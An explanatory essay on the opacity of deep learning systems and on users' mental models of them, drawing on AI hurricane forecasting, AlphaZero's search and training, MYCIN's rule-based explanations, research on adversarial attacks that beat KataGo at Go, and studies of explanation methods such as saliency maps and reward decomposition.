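# The opacity of deep learning systems and users' mental models of how they work

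## Mental models and what users need from them

People who work with a deep learning system need some idea of what it will do and when it will be wrong. The system learns its task through training, an automatic procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system performs well. Engineers do not choose these numbers, and few people can interpret them. The system is therefore opaque, meaning that people cannot explain or predict its behaviour from what they can see of it, even when its code is public. Users still form a simplified picture of the system, which psychologists call a mental model, and act on it. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and machine learning study how to make users' mental models more accurate and whether this improves their decisions.

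Hurricane forecasters routinely face this problem. In October 2026, the US National Hurricane Center had to issue its first forecast for a still unnamed storm. The physics-based systems, which solve equations for how the atmosphere moves, kept changing their projections and mostly showed a weak storm. A Google DeepMind neural network, which learns from past weather, showed a Category 2 hurricane on a different track. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* describes how the forecasters shaped their forecast to match DeepMind's. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that the conventional systems had at first sent the storm toward southeastern Louisiana. Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2, in the region DeepMind's system had indicated from the start.

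Nobody at the Center could explain why the system was right. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who has advised the Center, told KJZZ that forecasters do not know why such systems succeed or fail. The Center's forecasters trusted the system for other reasons. In 2025 they had relied largely on DeepMind's output to predict that Hurricane Melissa, then a Category 1 storm, would reach Category 5, and it did. They had helped Google train the system on the Center's records of past storms. They also knew a typical weakness of AI systems. Michael Brennan, the Center's director, told KSL that some earlier ones, built on data that were not specific to hurricanes, had predicted a storm's path well but its strength badly. For Isaias, DeepMind's system predicted the path best, while the Center's own blend of several systems did better on strength.

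### What a mental model is

The psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality, which people use to anticipate events. Philip Johnson-Laird developed this idea into a theory of reasoning in the early 1980s. He proposed that people reason by imagining possibilities that fit the facts, and reject a conclusion when they find that it is false in one of them.

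Engineers and designers use the term more practically. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) defines mental models as knowledge structures that people use to describe, explain and predict the world around them. These structures are held in long-term memory and change slowly, unlike situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of the present moment. For example, a forecaster's mental model might include the belief that a system is weak on storm strength, while her situation awareness includes knowing that tonight's run has shifted the track east. She needs the mental model to judge how much weight to give that shift. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, an older report on what software users know, describes how people can also "run" a mental model by imagining an action and seeing what would follow.

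Discussions of mental models easily confuse whose model is meant and what it is a model of. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguished four things. The target system, t, is the thing a person uses. C(t) is the conceptual model of t, an accurate, consistent and complete account that engineers, teachers or scientists devise. M(t) is the user's mental model, which develops through use. Researchers cannot observe M(t) directly, so they work with C(M(t)), their reconstruction of it from what users do and report. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a call for a workshop, point out that studies use interviews, prediction tests, drawings and other methods with differing assumptions, which makes their results hard to compare.

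Norman later added that a designer cannot give the conceptual model, C(t), directly to the user. The Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* summarises his point that designers reach users only through the "system image", meaning the product itself, which users interpret for themselves. A better system image can solve this problem for a pocket calculator, because its engineers know exactly what each button does. The engineers of a deep learning system can describe its training procedure and the layout of the network, but nobody has a complete account of why a given input leads to a given output, so a clearer manual cannot give users that conceptual model.

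### Why an incomplete model can serve

Norman did not think that users needed to know the conceptual model C(t). Their own mental models are usually technically inaccurate, but they must be functional. He watched people think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators. All of them had experience with the machines, and all of them pressed the CLEAR button more often than necessary. Some of the calculators did not need clearing between problems at all, but one needed two presses to clear everything. The habit made sense because always pressing several times worked on every calculator, so users did not have to remember which machine was which.

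Andrews and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, in which people simplify as far as they can while giving up as little performance as possible. Some performance is still lost. One woman in Norman's study was unsure what the calculator's CLEAR button would erase, so she refused to use its memory and wrote her partial results on paper. The gaps in her model made the calculator less convenient to use, but her caution kept the answers safe.

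Other errors can have more serious consequences. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who uses a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits files on the user's behalf. The programmer wrongly believes that the agent cannot read anything on the project's .gitignore list, which tells version-control software which files to leave out. As a result, the programmer may send confidential data to an outside company without noticing. A mental model can therefore omit almost everything about how a system works internally and still be good enough, provided that it is right about the behaviour the user's decision depends on.

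### How a system works and how it fails

The hurricane forecasters knew a lot about how DeepMind's system behaves and very little about how it turns a picture of the atmosphere into a track. Writers on mental models disagree about whether the term covers both kinds of knowledge. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* reserves it for knowledge of a system's components and internal processes, and treats knowledge of how to get things done as something simpler. Norman's functional standard and the definition in Andrews and colleagues allow a mental model to consist mostly of expectations about behaviour.

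The argument for understanding how a system works inside is that this knowledge carries over to new situations. The same report describes people who printed files on a university computer by typing long command strings they had memorised but could not decipher, and which worked only for that job. A user who understands what the parts of a system do can work out commands for new jobs and explain why a command went wrong. Sanchez and colleagues cite research in which understanding a system's mechanism improved performance, learning and the transfer of skills. However, much of that research concerned calculators, text editors and other devices whose mechanism someone could write down.

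A user who has to accept or reject a single output needs to know the system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. She can learn much of that boundary from experience, without knowing how the system works internally. But a track record covers only the conditions in which it was collected, and it becomes outdated when the system changes. Lowry told KJZZ that developers update AI forecasting systems within months or even weeks, but traditional ones once a year at best.

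Some useful knowledge falls between the two. Brennan's remark about training data gives forecasters a reason to expect that any system trained mainly on large-scale weather data, even one they have not yet tried, will have trouble predicting storm strength. It does this without explaining how the network computes a forecast.

### Shared mental models in teams

The hope that better mental models will help users comes partly from research on human teams. In the early 1990s the psychologists Converse, Salas and Cannon-Bowers proposed that a team works better when its members have a "shared mental model", meaning similar mental models of their task and of one another, because each member can then anticipate what the others will do and need.

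Most of the evidence reviewed by Andrews and colleagues links shared mental models to better team performance. In a field study of 71 military combat teams, similarity in how members saw the task predicted performance, as did similarity in how they saw the team. Studies of simulated air combat and business simulations found the same pattern. Accuracy also matters, since teammates can share a mistaken view, although some studies found that it had only a marginal effect. These results are largely correlations. Good communication helps a team build a shared model, and a shared model makes communication easier, so a well-run team would show both whichever came first. In many experiments, researchers gave teams shared displays or cross-training and assumed that a shared model followed, without measuring mental models.

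There is good reason to doubt that the finding carries over to a team of a person and a deep learning system. Human teammates build a shared model largely by stating their views, questioning one another and arguing. In one study, the teams that worked through disagreements were the ones that developed shared models. A deep learning system cannot take part in this exchange as a human teammate would. Andrews and colleagues describe getting such systems to explain their predictions as a major and largely unsolved problem. A language model will give reasons when a user asks, but they need not describe what produced the output.

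The adjustment is also one-sided. Two people can adapt to each other, and on many matters, such as which side of a corridor to walk on, any convention works if both follow it. When designers have fixed an AI system's behaviour, only one set of expectations is correct, and the user has to learn it. The user then needs accurate expectations more than shared ones.

When Andrews and colleagues wrote, there was little direct evidence that shared mental models between people and AI improve team performance. They found no formulation of these models that had been quantitatively linked to better performance. Gervits and colleagues had claimed the first empirical support in 2020, from a virtual task in which a person worked with several robots. But they compared robots with and without software for sharing models among themselves, and never examined the person's mental model. Hanna and Richards had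 found in 2018 that shared understanding and performance rose together in teams of people and animated characters, but they measured shared understanding by asking participants how much of it they felt.

Shneiderman argued in 2021 that calling AI systems teammates misleads users, and preferred terms such as "supertools". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) kept the metaphor because it draws attention to coordination, but acknowledged that current systems fall well short of being good teammates. Whether a system is called a supertool or a teammate, its users have the same need to predict what it will do.

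### Explanations, reliance and results

The most common proposal for improving users' mental models is to give them explanations of why a system produces its outputs. A local explanation concerns one output, for example why a forecasting system predicted that Isaias would move toward the Florida Panhandle. A global explanation concerns the system in general, for example which atmospheric measurements usually influence its forecasts most.

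Researchers use the term augmentation when people working with a system do better than people alone, and complementary performance, or synergy, when they also do better than the system alone. Suppose that a person answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, the system answers 80%, and the person with the system's advice answers 76%. This is augmentation without complementary performance, because the advice raises the person's accuracy by six percentage points but the system alone is still more accurate. Someone who cared only about accuracy would use the system by itself.

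A little arithmetic shows how a pair can end up at 76%. Assume that the person's errors and the system's errors are independent. Out of 100 questions both are then right on 56, only the system is right on 24, only the person is right on 14, and both are wrong on 6. The person decides whom to follow on the 38 questions where they disagree. If she accepts the system's answer in a fraction r of those cases, with no sense of which ones, the expected score is

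56 + 24r + 14(1 − r) = 70 + 10r.

At r = 0.6 the score is 76, and at r = 1, where she always accepts the system's answer, it is 80. Changing how much she trusts the system only moves the score between hers and the system's. To pass 80, she has to accept the system's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong, which requires some knowledge of its error boundary. If, when they disagree, she accepts 90% of the system's correct answers and keeps her own answer for half of its wrong ones, the pair scores 84.6.

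Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Rejecting correct output also lowers accuracy, and in the example where the pair scores 76%, it does so slightly more, by 9.6 points against 8.4 for overreliance. The pair's best possible score also depends on how much their errors overlap. If the system erred only on questions that the person also got wrong, the pair could score at most 80%, however well she understood the system.

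The 2025 hurricane season gives a rough real-life comparison between forecasters using AI and AI alone. The National Hurricane Center's verification report found that its official track forecasts generally beat most other guidance, but that the average of DeepMind's forecasts was slightly better at short range. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports a broader advantage, with AI ahead of the official forecast across nearly every forecast period. The forecasters could see AI output for most of that season, so on storm tracks, people with the system did no better than the best system alone. This was not a controlled test, because the same forecasters did not work the same storms with and without AI. Besides being accurate, forecasters have to keep forecasts steady from one update to the next and translate them into hazards that the public can act on.

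### From an intervention to better results

A designer who adds an explanation, a training course or a new display is counting on it to give users a better mental model of the system. The better model should then improve their reliance, so that they accept the system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and better reliance should improve results. *Human-AI Teaming*, a committee report, sets out similar conditions. The committee judged that people and AI together will not outperform either alone unless the people can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in time. This was expert opinion, and the committee did not test the conditions as a sequence.

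An explanation can fail to improve results at several points. Users may read it and predict the system no better than before. They may predict the system well but still defer to it under time pressure, or rely on it sensibly in a task where they and the system make the same errors. Results can also improve with no change in anyone's mental model. In 2026 the Hurricane Center added DeepMind's system to some of the consensus aids that blend several forecasts, one of the center's officials told AFP (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026). Such a blend can become more accurate even if forecasters understand DeepMind's system no better than before. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation worked as intended therefore have to measure users' understanding and reliance as well as the final results.

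## Why AlphaZero is hard to understand

AlphaZero is a program from the company DeepMind that plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It is useful for studying opacity because its designers published the method, and each step is short enough to write down. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program was given only the rules of each game and learned by playing against itself. Their fuller 2018 account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reports a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

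### The network and the search

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search that uses those evaluations to look ahead. The network is a function

(p, v) = f_θ(s).

Here s is the position and θ is all the numbers that training adjusts. For chess, s consists of 119 eight-by-eight grids. They record where each type of piece is now and was in the previous seven positions, which positions have repeated, which side is to move, who may still castle, and two move counts. The output p assigns a probability to every possible move. The output v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with 0 for a draw.

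The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network gives that position a value v, and the program uses v to update the average value of every move on the path and adds one to each move's visit count.

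At each step the simulation follows the move with the highest score. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, a guide from an open-source chess program with the same design, gives the score of a move a in position s as

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move. P(s, a) is the prior, the probability the network gave the move before any search. N(s, a) counts the visits to that move, N(s) counts the visits to all moves from the position, and c sets how widely the search explores. The second part of the score is large for a move with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. In AlphaZero, c rises slightly over time (Charles University, *NPFL122, Lecture 10*, 2021), but a constant is enough to show the mechanism. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

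### A worked example

Suppose that a position has three legal moves, that c = 1, and that the search has made 36 visits so far. The square root of 36 is 6, so the scores are:

| Move | Prior | Average value | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 24 | 0.10 + 0.60 × 6/25 = 0.244 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 + 0.30 × 6/11 ≈ 0.214 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.30 + 0.10 × 6/3 = 0.500 |

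The next simulation therefore goes through C. If the search ended at this point, AlphaZero would still play A, which has the most visits. If C's average value stayed at 0.30, the rule would keep selecting C, and after 23 more simulations C would have 25 visits to A's 24 and would become the move played. But a single network evaluation of −0.60 for the next position after C would lower C's average to 0 and its score to about 0.15, and the search would go back to A.

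A complete log of the computation shows how the search came to turn to C. C had the highest score because its average value was 0.30 and the search had tried it only twice. The average was 0.30 because the network gave two positions values of, say, 0.25 and 0.35. The network computed the 0.25 through a long series of multiplications and additions involving the numbers in θ. No entry in the log refers to an exposed king or a weak pawn, so a person could use it to reproduce the decision exactly without learning what made C look promising.

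The log does contain some chess that people can use. It lists the continuations the search examined, and where one ends in checkmate, the value comes from the rules and anyone can check it. Silver and colleagues published parts of such a tree for one position from the Stockfish match, at stages from 100 to a million simulations. At move 30 the search explored a pawn move to c6, but AlphaZero eventually played a pawn to d5. A strong player can follow the published lines and think of a good reason for d5. But the tree holds only visit counts and estimated values, so the player cannot tell from it whether that reason had anything to do with the choice.

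### Training through self-play

The numbers in θ start out random, and so does the play. AlphaZero then plays games against itself, running 800 simulations for each move. During training the program adds some random noise to the priors so that the search also tries moves with a low probability. The training procedure takes positions from these games and adjusts θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖².

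The first term compares the network's predicted result, v, with the actual result of the game, z. The second term compares the network's move probabilities, p, with π, the share of visits each move received in the search, and is smallest when the two match. The third term penalizes large numbers in θ, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the worked example, suppose the search had stopped after 59 visits, with 25 of them on C. C's share would be 25/59, or about 0.42, and training would push the network's prior for C up from 0.10 toward 0.42. The loss uses only the visit shares and the result of the game. Training would store whatever the search had found about C as small changes to a great many numbers in the network, with no explicit record of the finding.

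In the 2017 experiments, Silver and colleagues trained the chess network for about nine hours on 44 million games. The procedure adjusted the network's parameters, θ, 700,000 times, using 4,096 positions each time.

### Sources of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. A company or a state may keep an algorithm secret. People may lack the technical training to read it. Or it may work in a way and on a scale that people cannot follow even with access and training.

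AlphaZero is opaque mainly because of its scale. Secrecy and lack of technical training explain little, because DeepMind published the algorithm, including pseudocode, and its own specialists have studied the network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, detected many human chess concepts in the network but called their results far from a complete understanding (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021).

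AlphaZero's scale makes it hard to understand in several ways, which a comparison with Stockfish helps to separate. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat evaluated a position as a weighted sum of features, v = φ(s)ᵀw. People designed the features in φ, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and each had its own weight in w, so a programmer could print how much king safety contributed to any evaluation. AlphaZero's network has no designated feature for king safety. Such a concept may correspond to a pattern across many units, each of which may also be part of other patterns. The effect of each unit also depends on what the others are doing.

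AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess, a network whose structure matched the grid of the board, and almost nothing else. Earlier learning programs had usually started with some chess concepts. NeuroChess, for example, fed its network 175 handcrafted features. Because AlphaZero started with none, anyone who wants to know whether its network represents king safety must first define king safety and then look for it. This approach cannot find ideas for which people have no definition, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports evidence that AlphaZero has some such ideas.

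Designers had no more readable alternative to AlphaZero that played Go at a similar strength. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, describes how nobody managed to write successful heuristics for Go by hand, so programs had to learn them from game records or self-play.

AlphaZero's search adds to the difficulty. The program examines about 60,000 chess positions a second, too many for a person to read through. Stockfish examined even more, about 60 million a second, but its score for a move was easier to trace. It assumed that both sides play their best moves, so the score came from one position at the end of one line of play, which a person could look up. AlphaZero averages its evaluations of all the positions it has examined after a move, so no single line of play accounts for the score. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging makes the program stronger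 because errors in the network's evaluations tend to cancel out.

Experts can often judge a system whose workings they do not understand by checking its answers. This becomes difficult when the system plays better than they do. In several games against Stockfish, AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term advantage. A grandmaster who thinks such a sacrifice is a mistake has to consider that she may be wrong. She therefore cannot learn much about where the program fails from disagreeing with it, at least until the game is over.

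Finally, retraining changes the system. Silver and colleagues found that separate training runs reached similar strength, but equally strong networks may make different mistakes. Some evidence on this comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program that Wu trained through the same kind of self-play as AlphaZero (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to exploit particular versions of KataGo. An opponent that beat the latest version also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. Opponents that exploited that earlier version failed against the later ones.

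### MYCIN, a system with a readable trace

Older AI systems left a record of their steps that users could read. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for patients with blood infections or meningitis. People had written its medical knowledge as if-then rules. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter on the project's history, says that each question MYCIN asked the doctor came from a rule it was considering. To help with debugging, Edward Shortliffe, who developed the program, added a RULE command that displayed this rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the question to a doctor, so they wrote a translator for the rules.

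A doctor could ask MYCIN why it wanted a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and receive the relevant rules in reply. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, thought that both experts and non-experts would be more willing to use a program that could explain its actions. In the worked example, asking "why C?" leads back to a value of 0.25 that nobody can explain further, whereas MYCIN's rules were statements about medicine that a doctor could accept or dispute.

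These explanations were less complete than they looked. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that its rules were based on medical knowledge that they did not state. One rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight but did not mention that the drug discolours growing teeth. This gap became obvious when researchers built a teaching program on top of MYCIN and were surprised by how little its explanations helped students.

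The doctors who contributed MYCIN's rules knew the reasons missing from the system, and Clancey proposed adding this deeper knowledge explicitly. For AlphaZero, there is nobody who can explain the value of 0.25, so researchers can only study the network from outside and propose reasons that fit. MYCIN's readable trace also depended on experts being able to put their knowledge into rules, which nobody had managed to do well enough for Go.

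### Failures that Go experts did not foresee

People who cannot see how a system works might still know from long experience where it fails. KataGo is a good test of this because enthusiasts and professionals have used it since 2019 to practise and to analyse games. Its developer has also released the program and its whole training history. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. In self-play, a program already faces an opponent that is trying to win, so they reasoned that training should have removed any weakness that was easy to find.

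Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position while it searched, but it had no direct access to the numbers inside. In the games it could only make ordinary legal moves. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by steering KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

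The researchers trained a new adversary against the protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. In this "cyclic" attack, KataGo builds a large ring of connected stones, fails to detect that the ring is in danger, and loses all of it at once. The adversary won 95.7% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million simulations per move, which would take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

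The adversary is generally a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. In the games KataGo lost to it, KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and fell sharply shortly before the end, often one move before the capture. A person relying on that figure would have been confident of winning from a lost position.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players repeated the attack against KataGo and several other strong programs. AlphaZero's design is also vulnerable. Wang and colleagues describe separate work in which Timbers and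 colleagues attacked a replica of AlphaZero at Go. Their attack won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations per move.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting some of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but further training produced a variant of the attack that worked. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo that had received more of this training, along with two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

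| Defending program | Attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, with the passing rule | Cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | New cyclic variant | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo December 2023, with more such training | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
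| KataGo December 2023, with more such training | New cyclic variant | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo May 2024, also trained on the two attacks above | New cyclic variant | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic variant | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | New cyclic variant | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

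The amount of search varies between rows, so the rows cannot be ranked by win rate alone. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Nobody had seen this failure before, although KataGo's training had included that rule.

The defences made attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Training against a known attack took little compute and was effective against that attack, but it did not protect against new variants, even though a human player would find them about as easy to deal with. In the January 2025 version of their paper, Tseng and colleagues still report that none of the three defences withstood newly trained adversaries.

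Experts also had trouble explaining the weakness once they knew about it. KataGo's developer suggested that the convolutional network had learned to use local patterns to judge whether a group of stones was safe, a method that would fail for large rings. The vision transformer tested whether the convolutional design was to blame, and it lost to the same kind of attack. Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play itself a likely cause, but they have not shown this. Wang and colleagues had found that a few channels in the 26th layer of KataGo's network reacted very differently when they changed a single stone to break the ring. This gives researchers a place to look, but it does not explain why the network misjudges the ring.

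These results show that experts can know a system's average strength very well and still misjudge its error boundary. They matter less to someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, where such positions seldom arise. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness in the three years before their attack. They tested only Go programs, which they acknowledge may be unusually vulnerable. The results therefore do not show that AlphaZero has a comparable weakness in chess. It took a specially trained program to find the cyclic attack, but people could then describe it in a few sentences and tell novices how to defend against it.

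## The case for explaining the system's reasons

MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children because the drug can stain their teeth. A doctor who knew this reason, and not just the rule, had a basis for making an exception when a child had a dangerous infection and no good alternative treatment. The case for explaining a deep learning system rests on the same advantage. Users who know the system's reasons know which features are likely to matter in a situation that its track record does not cover.

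Explanations can also expose a system that performs well for a bad reason. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues added hint pixels to the images of a video game. Some agents learned to rely on the hints and ignore the rest of the screen. Such an agent may play well while the hints are present, so the problem can't be detected from its score. The results suggested that people without AI training could identify these agents using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a system's output.

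An explanation helps in this way only if it describes what actually produced the output and the user draws the right general lesson from it. An explanation of a single output leaves most of the generalising to the user.

### Feature attribution and saliency maps

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. Suppose a lender's system adds 2 points for every £10,000 of income, subtracts 3 for every missed payment, and approves a loan at 5 points. An applicant who earns £40,000 and has missed two payments scores 8 − 6 = 2 points and is refused. The attribution, +8 for income and −6 for missed payments, is exact because the system only adds and subtracts. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so there is no single correct way to divide up the output.

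One family of methods uses the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the system's score S would change if each input x changed very slightly. A saliency map shows the size of the gradient at every pixel of an image. The gradient can mislead when the score has levelled off. Suppose S equals x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though removing the feature would lower the score from 1 to 0.

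Integrated gradients, one of the methods that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe, deals with this by adding up the gradient along a path from a baseline x̄, which stands for the absence of the feature, to the actual input:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The attribution is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full difference the feature made. The result depends on the baseline, which the designer chooses. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even if the system relied on it.

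Perturbation methods change part of the input and run the system again. In the AlphaZero example, the network gave a value of 0.25 to the position after move C. A researcher could delete one pawn from that position and rerun the network. If the value fell to 0.05, the pawn's saliency would be 0.20. Repeating this for every piece would show which ones the evaluation depended on, but not whether the pawn mattered because it shielded the king or because it was close to promotion.

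### Counterfactual, contrastive and example-based explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The loan applicant would have reached 5 points with one missed payment instead of two, or with an income of £55,000. Both explanations are true, and the designer has to decide which to show her.

A contrastive explanation gives the reason a system chose one output rather than a particular alternative. In the worked example, AlphaZero would play A rather than C because the search had visited A more often. This accurately describes the search but does not explain the network's values.

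Example-based explanations show the user past cases that resemble the present one, or the training cases that most influenced the output. A radiologist might see the five earlier scans that the network represents most similarly to the current one, with their confirmed diagnoses. She can use her expertise to judge whether they are good comparisons, but she has to work out which feature the network matched.

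Researchers disagree about how much users gain from such explanations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared 37 studies of AI assistance. In some, counterfactuals increased trust because users felt better informed and spent longer considering the recommendation. Others found no such benefit and suggested that counterfactuals only added mental work. The survey counts any evidence against a recommendation as a counterfactual, so part of the disagreement may come from comparing different kinds of evidence. Greater trust is also a poor sign of understanding, since users can trust a system they cannot predict.

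### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition applies to agents that learn from rewards, such as points in a game. For each action a in a state s, the agent learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. If the rewards fall into meaningful types, a designer can have the agent learn a separate estimate Q_c for each type c, so that

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

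Suppose that an agent in a battle game has these estimates:

| Action | Damage done | Damage taken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | +6 | −4 | +2 |
| Retreat | +1 | −1 | 0 |

With only the totals, the user can see that the agent scores attacking above retreating, but not why. The components show that it predicts taking four times as much damage by attacking, but also doing more damage in return. She can use this to work out what the agent would do in a new case. If a stronger enemy raised the expected damage taken to 7 and nothing else changed, attacking would total −1 and the agent would retreat.

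The agent learns each component from experience. After an action it receives a reward R_c of each type, moves to a new state s′, and chooses its next action a′. It then updates the estimate:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α (R_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)).

The learning rate α sets how fast estimates change, and the discount γ sets how much future rewards count. Anderson and colleagues used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. If the estimate for damage done is 6, the attack immediately earns 3, and the estimate for the next action is 5, the new estimate is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 5) = 6.15. All the components use the same next action, so their estimates describe the same course of play and can be added together.

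This explanation has an advantage over a saliency map because the agent actually adds up these numbers when it chooses. But the explanation does not show why a network estimated the damage done at 6.

AlphaZero's only reward is the result of the game, so it has no separate rewards for reward decomposition to identify. Someone could split a value of 0.25 into, say, a 45% chance of winning minus a 20% chance of losing, but this would not relate the value to anything on the board. A designer could add rewards for capturing pieces, but the resulting program would have a different goal and might no longer make the long-term sacrifices that AlphaZero made against Stockfish.

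### Teaching people how a music recommender works

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) distinguish a functional mental model, which covers how to use a system, from a structural one, which covers how and why it works. They argue that users need a structural model when the system does something unexpected and they want to correct it. To test this, they built AuPair, an internet radio service with more than 36,000 songs. Users named an artist, heard music by similar artists, and could then steer the service by rating songs or by telling it, for example, to prefer garage rock.

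The researchers randomly divided 62 people into two groups. Only one person reported any familiarity with computer science. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on using the service, AuPair. One group had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it calculated the similarity between artists from the words people used to describe them, and what it measured in the audio files. Participants then used AuPair on their own over five days.

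A six-question test measured their understanding. Each question described a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. The group with the extra lesson scored significantly higher on both the first day (p = 0.004) and the fifth (p < 0.001). Neither group's average changed significantly between those days, so people learned little about the system just by using it. Those without the extra lesson nevertheless became more confident that they understood it. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the other group's 5.3.

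The evidence that this understanding improved results is weaker. Neither the extra lesson nor a participant's final score predicted satisfaction with the playlists. People whose scores rose most during the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the service was worth the effort, but improvement accounted for only about 7% of the variation in answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Enjoying the service might also have led people both to learn more about it and to rate it more highly. The lesson did not seem to add much mental work, as the two groups reported similar workloads.

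Sanchez and colleagues cite this experiment among their evidence that understanding a mechanism helps users. It is stronger evidence that people can learn and remember a mechanism than that they get more out of the system by doing so. The experimenters could also write their lesson because they knew how AuPair selected songs, whereas nobody can yet write an equivalent lesson for AlphaZero's network.

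### Explaining an agent in a strategy game

Anderson and colleagues tested explanations of an agent they had trained over 30,000 games. In each game, the agent was a tank that repeatedly had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. It gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. Six small neural networks, each with a single layer of 64 hidden units, estimated six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts.

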